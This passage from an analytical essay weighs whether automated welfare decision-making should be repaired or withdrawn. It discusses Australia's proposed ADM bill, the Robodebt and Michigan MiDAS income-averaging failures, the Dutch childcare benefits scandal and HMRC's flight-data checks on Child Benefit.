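Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to make safeguards compulsory across the federal government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the main requirements as openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and a power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, would oversee a public register of systems. At least 23 agencies use automated decisions and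 only four disclose this on their websites, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that agencies would have to assess risks and explain decisions to the people affected, and that the bill would generally ban automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

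The override matters because, for most of a year, the people assessing older Australians for support could not change a result they thought was wrong. They entered their findings into a tool that fixed the level of funding. In the policy paper behind the bill, Chaney explains that reviewers could not change the result either. They could only assess the person again and enter the new answers into the same tool. She wants outside reviewers to be able to make high-risk decisions afresh, because a review that has to use the same formula can't correct a fault in it. The government has since allowed overrides in aged care, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

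In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney says that automation can process routine decisions faster and more consistently, freeing officials for complex cases. The government is unlikely to support her bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

Even a law like this might leave the main causes of harm in place. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harms, but do little about the more powerful structural reasons such schemes are a risk.

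### Tools that are too complicated to explain

Supporters of repair also set limits on automation. Gilman writes that social services should not use a system if it is too complicated for anyone to explain its results. Chaney suggests that AI tools may be unlawful if they can't produce meaningful reasons, and that some uses may be unacceptably risky whatever the safeguards. Citron would not automate any policy that requires discretion. Signs of such a policy include a law that says an official "may" do something and a rule that lets people plead circumstances no programmer could have anticipated.

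Together, these limits would bar software from making a finding of fraud, because a person has to judge intent. They would also rule out a risk score as complicated as Rotterdam's unless the city could explain why a particular person received a high score. For tools like these, supporters of repair and of withdrawal want the same thing in practice. They would disagree about a simpler score that worked, because a supporter of repair would have reason to use it, while someone who objects to scoring claimants at all would not.

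It is also unclear how much explanation is enough. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73, which is an explanation of sorts but doesn't let them check the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart proposes a right to rerun the system with altered facts and see whether the result changes, which would not require the owner to reveal how the model works. An agency could use this right to defend a tool that Gilman would prohibit. I think Gilman's rule is safer for benefits, since few claimants have the time or help to run experiments on a model.

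### Proving that a decision was wrong

The best objection to withdrawal is that it would make errors harder to prove. If an official wrongly decides that a woman is not homeless, nobody can repeat the interview with the same official and only one fact changed. A fixed program gives the same result for the same facts, so her lawyer could change one fact at a time until the fault appeared, and the agency could then search for everyone else it had affected. Stewart makes a similar point about algorithms in general, whose repeated decisions leave patterns that outsiders can verify. In one American case, a federal agency used output data from a company's hiring software to show that it had filtered out older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000.

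Stewart also studied 168 legal disputes over algorithms in areas including benefits, housing and employment. Among the disputes that had ended, people who got at least some access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and people who got none won one of 11. Stewart warns that stronger cases may be more likely to get access, and a single researcher classified all the disputes. The study also didn't compare these with disputes over human decisions, so it can't show that a program's errors are easier to prove than an official's.

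Agencies can withdraw automated systems and still keep records. Officials can make decisions themselves and enter the facts and their reasons into a computer, as Citron recommends for discretionary decisions. A program's consistency is harder to replace, although in Colorado it also meant that the same mistakes were repeated across the whole state. The objection to withdrawal is therefore strongest for eligibility rules with a full audit trail, because a claimant can redo the calculation. It is weak for a secret fraud score, which gives the claimant nothing to check.

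## The case for withdrawing automated decisions

Supporters of withdrawal want governments to remove automated decisions from some welfare processes, even where repair could make those decisions more accurate. If a fraud score flags too many honest people, they ask whether the agency should score claimants at all, whereas supporters of repair try to correct the score. Supporters of withdrawal often treat three demands as one, although each would remove different systems.

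### Three separate demands

One demand is to end the risk scoring of claimants. Agencies could no longer rank people by their resemblance to past cases, even if officials made every decision that followed. DWP would have to abandon the model it is testing to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. This ban would not have stopped Robodebt, which calculated debts from averaged income and scored nobody. Amnesty International and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net were among the organisations that asked France's highest administrative court in 2024 to stop the family benefits agency from scoring claimants.

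Others want to ban automated adverse decisions. Software could still score claims, calculate payments and approve applications, but an official would have to decide before an agency refused, cut, stopped or reclaimed a benefit. This rule would have stopped Robodebt and would allow DWP's model. In *Austerity Intelligence*, De Liban (2025) comes closest to this position when he urges campaigners to present AI as "an illegitimate way to make key life decisions". He spent 12 years as a legal aid lawyer in Arkansas before founding TechTonic Justice, a non-profit that works with low-income people harmed by AI. Read literally, his phrase would also rule out letting software approve a claim. But *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) discusses how people should oversee AI in public benefits, so De Liban evidently expects some of these systems to remain.

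The remaining demand is never to automate discretion. Under this rule, software could refuse a claim when the applicant's income is over the limit, because that requires no judgment, but it could not decide whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment. Citron holds this view, and Chaney's bill would write it into Australian law with some exceptions. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on extreme poverty, gives an example of what can happen without such a rule in *Report of the Special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019). Australian jobseekers had to report their activities through an online dashboard, and if they missed an obligation, the system could suspend their payments with no official involved. The system used no risk score, so a ban on scoring would not have applied to it.

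Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that no policy can anticipate every circumstance, and that officials who cannot depart from a rule seem cruel and devoid of common sense. This is a practical reason to leave discretion to people. Officials who lose their discretion sometimes work around the system. According to Alston, after Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014, caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get claimants treated fairly.

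Alston himself makes none of these demands in full, and neither does Eubanks, although campaigners for withdrawal rely heavily on arguments like theirs.

### The digital poorhouse

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks calls the new systems a "digital poorhouse". The old poorhouse's reputation discouraged people from asking for help, and Eubanks argues that eligibility software and risk scores also deter poor people and subject them to investigation. She thinks the digital version is worse in one respect, because people in a poorhouse ate at the same table and could unite, whereas software sorts claimants into small groups that never meet.

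Her main remedy is "universal floors", which include fully funded public programmes, good pay and support for people who care for others. She argues for them in Scientific American because poverty is so common, citing research that 51 percent of Americans will spend some time below the poverty line between the ages of 20 and 64, and that nearly two thirds will use a means-tested programme. With these floors in place, agencies would have fewer decisions to make about who deserves help. In the meantime, she asks agencies to test whether their models cause the harm they predict, to keep the power to stop a harmful system, and to compensate people it has hurt.

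Supporters of scoring often compare it to triage, in which a hospital with too few doctors treats the most urgent patients first. Eubanks replies that accepting a shortage of basic help is itself a political choice. This reply is stronger in Britain or the United States than in Togo, where the emergency money could not reach everyone.

Alston's report covers more countries, drawing on about 60 submissions, 22 of them from governments, from 34 countries, and on his visits to the United States and Britain. He found that governments had often digitised welfare while cutting budgets, narrowing eligibility and toughening sanctions. He feared that governments would come to use unlimited data matching to punish the slightest irregularity in a claimant's records, while sparing the well-off the same scrutiny.

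Yet Alston recommended regulation. He wanted laws that make technology companies respect human rights, a genuine non-digital way to claim every benefit, and systems that claimants help to design. He also thought the same technology could raise poor people's living standards if governments started with that aim instead of fighting fraud and saving money. He conceded that readers could reasonably call his report one-sided, but answered that the digital welfare state already had plenty of advocates. His report is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

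### The choice to police poor people

The structural argument for withdrawal, which draws on both writers, has six premises:

1. The state chooses to police poor people before anyone asks how accurate the tool is.
2. Past enforcement supplies the data from which a score learns.
3. A score judges a person by what similar people did.
4. Automation moves the burden of proof to the people least able to carry it.
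5. One fault harms thousands of people at once.
6. Making the tool fairer lends legitimacy to the policy behind it.

If all six claims are true, an agency could repair a tool and still leave most of the harm in place. Evidence could disprove some of them, while others are moral judgements.

SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked official records to look for fraud, is a clear example of the prior choice to police poor people. Zajko points out that the government ran it in low-income or "problem" neighbourhoods. Even a perfectly accurate system could only have caught people who lived there. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, adds that flagging poor families at the same rate for every race solves nothing if mass surveillance of the poor is itself wrong. Eubanks suggests asking whether the public would tolerate the same tool if an agency aimed it at people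 who were not poor.

The best objection to withdrawing automated decisions is that the complaint is about policy rather than software. If a government treats claimants too harshly, its opponents should change the law, because officials could continue the same investigations by hand without the software. American officials used no computers when they raided single mothers' homes at midnight. Zajko, a critic of welfare surveillance, comes close to this view. He writes that we have more to fear from repeating the old harms of automation and bureaucracy than from anything specific to AI.

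Supporters of withdrawal can reply that software lets an agency apply a harsh policy to more people than its staff could handle. When every investigation needs an official, staffing limits the number of investigations, whereas Robodebt could send debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. This reply holds only where a staff shortage was limiting the policy, which researchers could check by counting investigations and debts before and after an agency automates. These counts could not settle whether the state should watch benefit claimants more closely than, say, people who owe tax.

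### Learning from past suspicion

A fraud model usually learns from cases that investigators chose to open. If they mostly investigated lone parents, the model has many examples of irregular claims by lone parents and few by anyone else. O'Sullivan argues that the model then treats a group's extra scrutiny in the past as a sign of risk.

The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, launched in August 2016 to score families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect. The tool draws on county records from jails, probation, mental health services, benefits offices and schools. A family that pays for its own therapist or addiction treatment leaves no such record, so Eubanks argues that the model in effect counts the use of public services as a danger to children.

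People in the county reported African-American families about three times as often as white families, and biracial families about four times as often. The officials who screened the reports added much less to the gap. An earlier study found that they sent 69 percent of cases with African-American or biracial children for investigation, compared with 65 percent of cases with white children. A model can therefore learn from skewed records even where officials treat cases roughly evenly.

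The premise is true of many existing scores, but an agency could avoid much of this in a new one by training its model on a random sample. A model trained on SNAP's representative audits, for example, would learn from what the auditors found rather than from whom investigators had suspected. Critics can fairly answer that such audits identify wrong payments but not intent, so the model could learn to predict mistakes but not fraud. Random samples would still remove the main problem.

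Even with a good sample, an official can learn from a score only how often people like this claimant had irregular claims. Alston objects to deciding an individual's rights from predictions about a group. But every rule generalises. An income limit treats two households with the same earnings alike, even if one has far higher costs. A caseworker who judges new claimants by the ten dishonest ones they remember is also generalising, from much less data.

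People can know a rule in advance and see whether they meet it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's risk of an accident. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers fail more often. Families can't plan because nobody knows when a child will qualify, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. An age limit also keeps some safe drivers off the road, but they know when they will become eligible.

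The reply is weaker when a score only selects claims for review, because nobody loses a benefit through the score alone. Zajko would answer that welfare surveillance harms people even when every decision is correct, because they find it intrusive and controlling. Someone who agrees should prefer random reviews, even if they burden a larger number of honest claimants. The disagreement is about whether being singled out for resembling other people is worse than being picked by chance, so measuring accuracy cannot settle it.

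### Who must prove the mistake

Alston writes that digital welfare systems have in many ways reversed the burden of accountability. The state is supposed to answer to citizens for their standard of living, but claimants have to keep proving, often online, that they deserve help. In Britain in 2019, 11.9 million people, 22 percent of the population, lacked the digital skills needed for everyday life.

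De Liban's clients lost benefits after software wrongly listed them as owning bank accounts or property. A claimant then has to prove that an account belongs to someone else, without knowing how the program made the match. Such mismatches may become more common. Medicaid and SNAP will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and states are using AI for some of the extra work, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Axios warns that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications, can cause eligible people to lose their benefits.

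Claimants had to prove their eligibility long before computers, and automation can relieve them of the task, as automatic Medicaid renewal does. Critics can reply that this helps only when the records support the claim. When records conflict, the claimant usually has to sort out the problem. A legislature could change that by requiring the agency to prove an overpayment before it reclaims any money.

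The burden therefore depends on how governments write the law and design the system. Researchers could measure it by comparing how many documents claimants had to supply, and how many eligible people gave up, before and after automation. This premise is a good reason to ban automated adverse decisions, but no reason to ban automatic approvals.

### How far one fault spreads

*Inescapable AI* (TechTonic Justice, 2024) concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million low-income Americans, defined as those with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. The count includes 73 million people in Medicaid. It uses a definition of AI broad enough to include much older and simpler automation, and it covers everyone exposed to a system, whether or not the system harmed them.

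The organisation also argues, independently of those totals, that an automated system can harm many more people than a single official, whose mistakes affect only the people that official deals with. *Inescapable AI* cites an algorithm that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and a system that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in Michigan. Most of the harm came within months of each system's launch.

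Human welfare offices have also harmed people on this scale. A prejudice shared by thousands of caseworkers, or a cruel instruction from head office, can affect every claimant in a state. TechTonic Justice replies that people who make decisions for the masses generally have to do so through formal policy, with at least some public scrutiny, whereas software lets even junior decision-makers act on a large scale unnoticed. De Liban adds that human errors are generally easier to challenge. Stewart's work on legal disputes suggests this is not always true, because a program repeats its mistakes in a pattern that outsiders can detect. An agency that is willing to correct a program can also fix it for everyone at once.

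One software fault can harm thousands of people. Determining whether automated offices do more harm in total than offices where many officials make separate mistakes requires error rates from before and after a launch. Colorado's error rate more than doubled, which supports the critics, but this is evidence from one badly tested system.

A fair comparison must also include the people automation helps. De Liban writes that no use of AI has improved access to benefits, jobs or housing on a scale that matches its harms. If AI includes ordinary eligibility software, as it does in his organisation's count, he has to weigh automatic Medicaid renewals and free school meals against the wrongful cuts.

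### Fairer tools and harsh policies

Supporters of withdrawal also worry that repairing automated systems will protect bad policies. If a fraud score has passed a bias audit, a minister may find it easier to defend the investigations that follow. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage". In his view, institutions adopt algorithms to avoid facing deeper failures, then adopt fairness measures to avoid facing the algorithms' failures.

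His evidence comes mostly from hiring. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let independent auditors test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Testing for bias is easier, and it seems to have brought these companies good publicity.

The objection is that claimants need protection now. If campaigners refuse to improve a biased score because they hope for a better welfare system, the score will keep harming people, and the better system may never come. Testing can also weaken support for a tool, as it did in Amsterdam. Oregon dropped a child protection tool after critics found racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny. Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. This premise has the least evidence of the six, and it is a poor reason to leave a harmful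 system unrepaired while it is still running.

### Seven shortcomings of prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, makes a narrower argument. It examines whether these systems deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise. It leaves structural objections aside, partly because the officials who buy a system can dismiss them as somebody else's responsibility.

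"Against Predictive Optimization" defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and making a decision about them based on the prediction. Indiana's eligibility system falls outside the definition because programmers wrote its rules by hand. Fraud scores fit it a little loosely, because a claim is already either irregular or not when the model scores it. The future outcome the model predicts is what an investigator will find.

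The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of them closely. They identified seven shortcomings, each arising from an ordinary step in building or using a model.

Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A family in Allegheny may get a high score because of abuse or because of poverty, and the score does not distinguish the two. Yet money or housing could help a poor family more than an investigation would. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including all four who wrote the earlier paper, have since discussed treating such problems as choices between interventions and estimating what each would change.

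Developers often lack enough data on the outcome they want to predict. Allegheny County had too few child deaths and near-deaths to train a model on, so the designers trained it to predict placement in foster care within two years of a report. The model therefore predicts a decision by the county and the courts, which may not reflect whether anyone mistreated the child.

The people a model scores may also differ from the people it was trained on, or their lives may change. Researchers call this distribution shift. Togo's phone model, for instance, became less precise over time.

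Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a project that gave researchers thousands of facts about each child in a long-running study. The researchers' machine-learning models predicted the children's later circumstances about as well as simple formulas with a few variables, and neither was accurate. The creators of the Allegheny tool put its accuracy at predicting foster placement at 77 percent and compared it to a mammogram's, but later found that their original estimates were too optimistic.

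Unequal error rates between groups can be mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a score flags 100 of 1,000 claimants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, half of the flagged claims and 5 percent of the unflagged ones turn out to be irregular, so whether a claim is flagged means the same thing in both groups. But the first group has 905 people with correct claims, of whom the score flags 50, or 5.5 percent. The second has 770, of whom it flags 200, or 26 percent. A person with a correct claim is therefore nearly five times as likely to be flagged in the second group. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise both the meaning of a flag and the rate of false positives, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

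Giving people a real chance to challenge a score is expensive. The agency has to explain the result, show the claimant the data, and pay staff to hear appeals, which reduces the savings that justified the system. A technical fault once gave some Allegheny families wrong scores, and they had no way to find out or correct the error.

Finally, people change their behaviour once they know someone is scoring them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Parents in Allegheny who fear a high score may avoid services that could help them, which will make their records look better but may leave their children less safe.

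The study is limited evidence against scoring benefit claimants. The researchers chose the eight systems because they were consequential and widely used, so the sample can't show that every predictive system fails. None of the eight decides who gets a cash benefit. Several of the shortcomings also apply to officials, since caseworkers rely on imperfect signs and can be hard to challenge. The paper shows that developers promise too much, but not that officials would decide better without the scores.

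### Why the agency should justify the score

Wang and colleagues conclude that agencies and developers should have to show why a predictive system is not harmful before they use it. At present, campaigners and journalists have to prove the harm, one system at a time, usually without access to the data. The researchers argue that flaws from the normal steps of modelling will probably recur, so it makes sense to presume that the next system has them too. They offer 27 questions for an agency to answer before it uses a system.

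They also hold that power over people always needs a justification, and that some uses need a stronger one than others. A travel company that predicts who wants a holiday can do little harm. A benefits agency needs a strong justification because it acts for the state, claimants can't go elsewhere, and a wrong decision may leave them without food. A fraud score adds to that need because it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

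Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the published version (2024), they write instead that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms". Neither phrase amounts to a ban, since an agency could still answer the objections for a particular system.

One difficulty is that the old procedures don't have to pass the same test. If an agency must prove that a score is harmless but can keep relying on its caseworkers' hunches without such proof, claimants may end up with the worse of the two. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

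They suggest several alternatives. An agency could use a simple model that people can understand, or set priorities by published categories, as American states did when Covid vaccines were scarce. People knew that their age or job determined their place in the queue, so they could plan for it and argue about whether it was fair. When resources are short, an agency could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. For benefit reviews, it might publish the categories of claim that most often contain errors and draw names at random within each. This would probably find fewer overpayments than a good score, and publishing the categories might help some people avoid those categories.

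Narayanan adds that building a model and collecting its data take money that an agency could spend elsewhere. He cites work showing that, under certain conditions, a programme does more good by helping more people than by predicting more precisely who is worst off.

If DWP ran a fair trial and its model found more overpayments than random selection while sending fewer honest claimants to review, DWP would have met a large part of the burden that Wang and colleagues want to impose. People who object to judging claimants by what similar people did would still want the model withdrawn, but they would have to defend the extra reviews of honest claimants that random selection requires.

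## Wrongful debts and fraud accusations in four countries

Public agencies in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain have each stopped paying benefits to, or demanded money from, thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. People who want to repair these systems usually blame poor testing and management, while those who want to withdraw them blame the design. The design was at fault if innocent people would still have lost money when the software worked exactly as its designers intended.

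### Averaging a year's wages in Australia

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, which paid them accordingly. The tax office had less detailed records, which showed what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, compared the two sets of figures. Justice Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the software divided the tax office's total evenly between the fortnights and assumed that the person had earned that amount in each one.

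Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of wages while on benefit.

The size of her debt depends on the income test. Under a hypothetical test, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She had no income while claiming, so she was entitled to the A$600 she received. The software uses her average income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$150. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, when she owes nothing. The average is also A$1,000 too low for the fortnights when she was working, but this doesn't reduce the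 debt because she wasn't claiming then.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It was least reliable for people with casual or intermittent work, the group it was most often used on. Murphy points out that many people on benefits work this way, and that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem.

When the figures differed, the system automatically sent the claimant a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't reply, or sent too little evidence, the software treated the average as true and sent a second letter demanding repayment. The government could then take the money from tax refunds and bank accounts. Reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before. A court document in one test case, published by Victoria Legal Aid, argues that the government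 could have asked the claimant's employer for the information but didn't. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the software as a rigid set of business rules that allowed only predefined actions.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, was twice chased for a debt of more than A$14,000.

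Some people who received letters did owe money, so comparing tax records with claimants' reports could turn up real overpayments. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from its first settlement, mostly because officials had worked out their debts from payslips and bank statements rather than averaged income. It was unlawful to treat averaged income as proof of a debt when the claimant supplied no better evidence.

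### What Australian officials had been told

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation.

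The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left this out. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from what became Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes these findings at length.

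By the end of 2016 the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and the department resumed it.

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, gives reason to reconsider that conclusion. It found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct, and found that the other four people referred by the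 Royal Commission, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because some of the main admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

Claimants who appealed were often right, and by the end of May 2017 the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department did not change the scheme or appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everybody. Each tribunal ruling helped only one person, the weakness Citron saw in case-by-case hearings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish its important first-instance rulings on benefits, and that the department report significant ones to its most senior official.

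A court case ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports Justice Davies's finding that "no probative material" supported the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly over the year. The government also admitted that it had unlawfully added a 10 percent penalty and taken her tax refund.

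Judges have disagreed about how far officials knew they were breaking the law. When Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that they actually knew, and wrote that "one should usually choose a stuff up" over a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Beach, who had the Commission's findings, wrote in 2026 that continuing the scheme after 2017 was "clearly disreputable". Because he was also approving a settlement, no court has held a trial on whether officials knowingly abused their powers.

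The settlement that Beach approved on 23 June 2026 provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million and the refunds. Most people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. A new category covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments will not start until mid-2028.

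The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount, so nearly three quarters of it is probably money the government was never owed. Excluding that money, a scheme meant to save A$1.7 billion has still cost over A$600 million in settlements and legal and administrative expenses.

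Robodebt's design was at fault. The software calculated the averages it was supposed to calculate, and it would have sent the woman in the example the same demand even if it had no bugs.

### Fraud findings without an official in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake over shorter periods. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported theirs weekly, but MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks. If a man earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost his job and then claimed benefits for seven weeks, he would seem to have earned about $460 every week, and so to have worked while claiming benefits.

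Unlike the Australian system, which generated only debt claims, MiDAS also generated fraud accusations. It sent claimants a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. Claimants had ten days to reply, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work, sometimes years earlier. If a claimant did not reply in time, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

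At the time, state law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 plus interest. The appeal period also began when the agency sent its decision, which might go to the same unread account.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS made about 40,000 findings of fraud with no official involved. Under pressure from members of Congress, Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 of these findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. This is the best-known figure for the system's accuracy, though some accounts mistakenly credit the review to the state's Auditor General. The agency had an interest in defending its decisions, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated how many were wrong.

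The agency later reviewed the rest and concluded that about 85 percent of all 40,195 automated findings were wrong, which is a more accurate figure for the whole system than 93 percent. It also reviewed 22,589 findings that had involved staff, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Staff involvement evidently helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But an office that wrongly accuses people of fraud in more than four out of ten cases is not a good model for human review. In both groups, "wrong" means that there was no fraud, though some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

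Published counts of how many of the accused went bankrupt range from about 1,000 to about 11,000, and none is reliable. Even an accurate count would include people who had lost their jobs and would have gone bankrupt anyway, so it could not show how many bankruptcies the accusations caused.

The agency stopped relying on software alone for fraud findings in 2015, after a union and several claimants had sued. Claimants waited much longer for compensation, because the state argued that they could not sue it for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

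MiDAS was also mostly a failure of design. Better wage data would have prevented many of the false discrepancies, but the agency had chosen to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. A claimant who never saw the questionnaire would therefore have been found guilty of fraud even if the rest of the system had worked well.

### The Dutch risk model and the repayment rule

Most of the financial damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came from a rule that officials applied and courts upheld. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, also used a discriminatory model, and the scandal is often attributed to a racist algorithm.

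The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare for working parents, who have to pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the amount afterwards.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past claims to score new ones by their risk of being incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. The model did not determine whether a parent had committed fraud or how much anyone had to repay. One of the factors it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which made foreign parents more likely to come under scrutiny. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax authority stopped using the model that year.

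The tax authority demanded these amounts because it read the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The parent is €500 short, but the tax authority demands all €10,000 back. If officials also decided that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused a repayment plan based on what the family could afford. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

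Many investigations of families did not start with the model. A team of officials looked for organised fraud by childminding agencies, and when it suspected an agency, the tax authority could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it. In one case in 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families. The National Ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017. That year an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised her superiors that the tax authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice.

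A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and judges for upholding it. The government resigned a month later, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The repayment rule clearly did more than the model to ruin people. Without the model, officials could still have investigated whole groups of parents and demanded back a year's benefit over a missing receipt. If the tax authority had kept the model but reclaimed only what people owed, foreign parents would still have faced unfair checks, but a €500 shortfall would have led to a far smaller bill. It is unclear how many of the victims the model first selected, so the exact amount of harm it caused is unknown.

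### Flight records and Child Benefit in Britain

Around 6.9 million British families receive Child Benefit, and a parent who moves abroad usually loses it. After the first claim, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, may not hear from a family again until the child is 16. It therefore tried to find parents who had left by matching its records against the Home Office's international travel data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how this went wrong.

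The data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before a flight, so they could include someone who had booked a trip and then cancelled it. The Home Office warned HMRC that these data alone could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll records for evidence that these people still had jobs in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches.

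HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks, and thought this justified stopping payments first. But on those figures, about 1,400 eligible families in the pilot lost their payments, at least temporarily.

Three things then changed before the wider rollout in August 2025:

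- HMRC dropped the payroll check at the start. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- Parents who had travelled to most European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, instead of a six-page one. HMRC had not tested it.
- The Home Office searched the last five years of travel instead of the last 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

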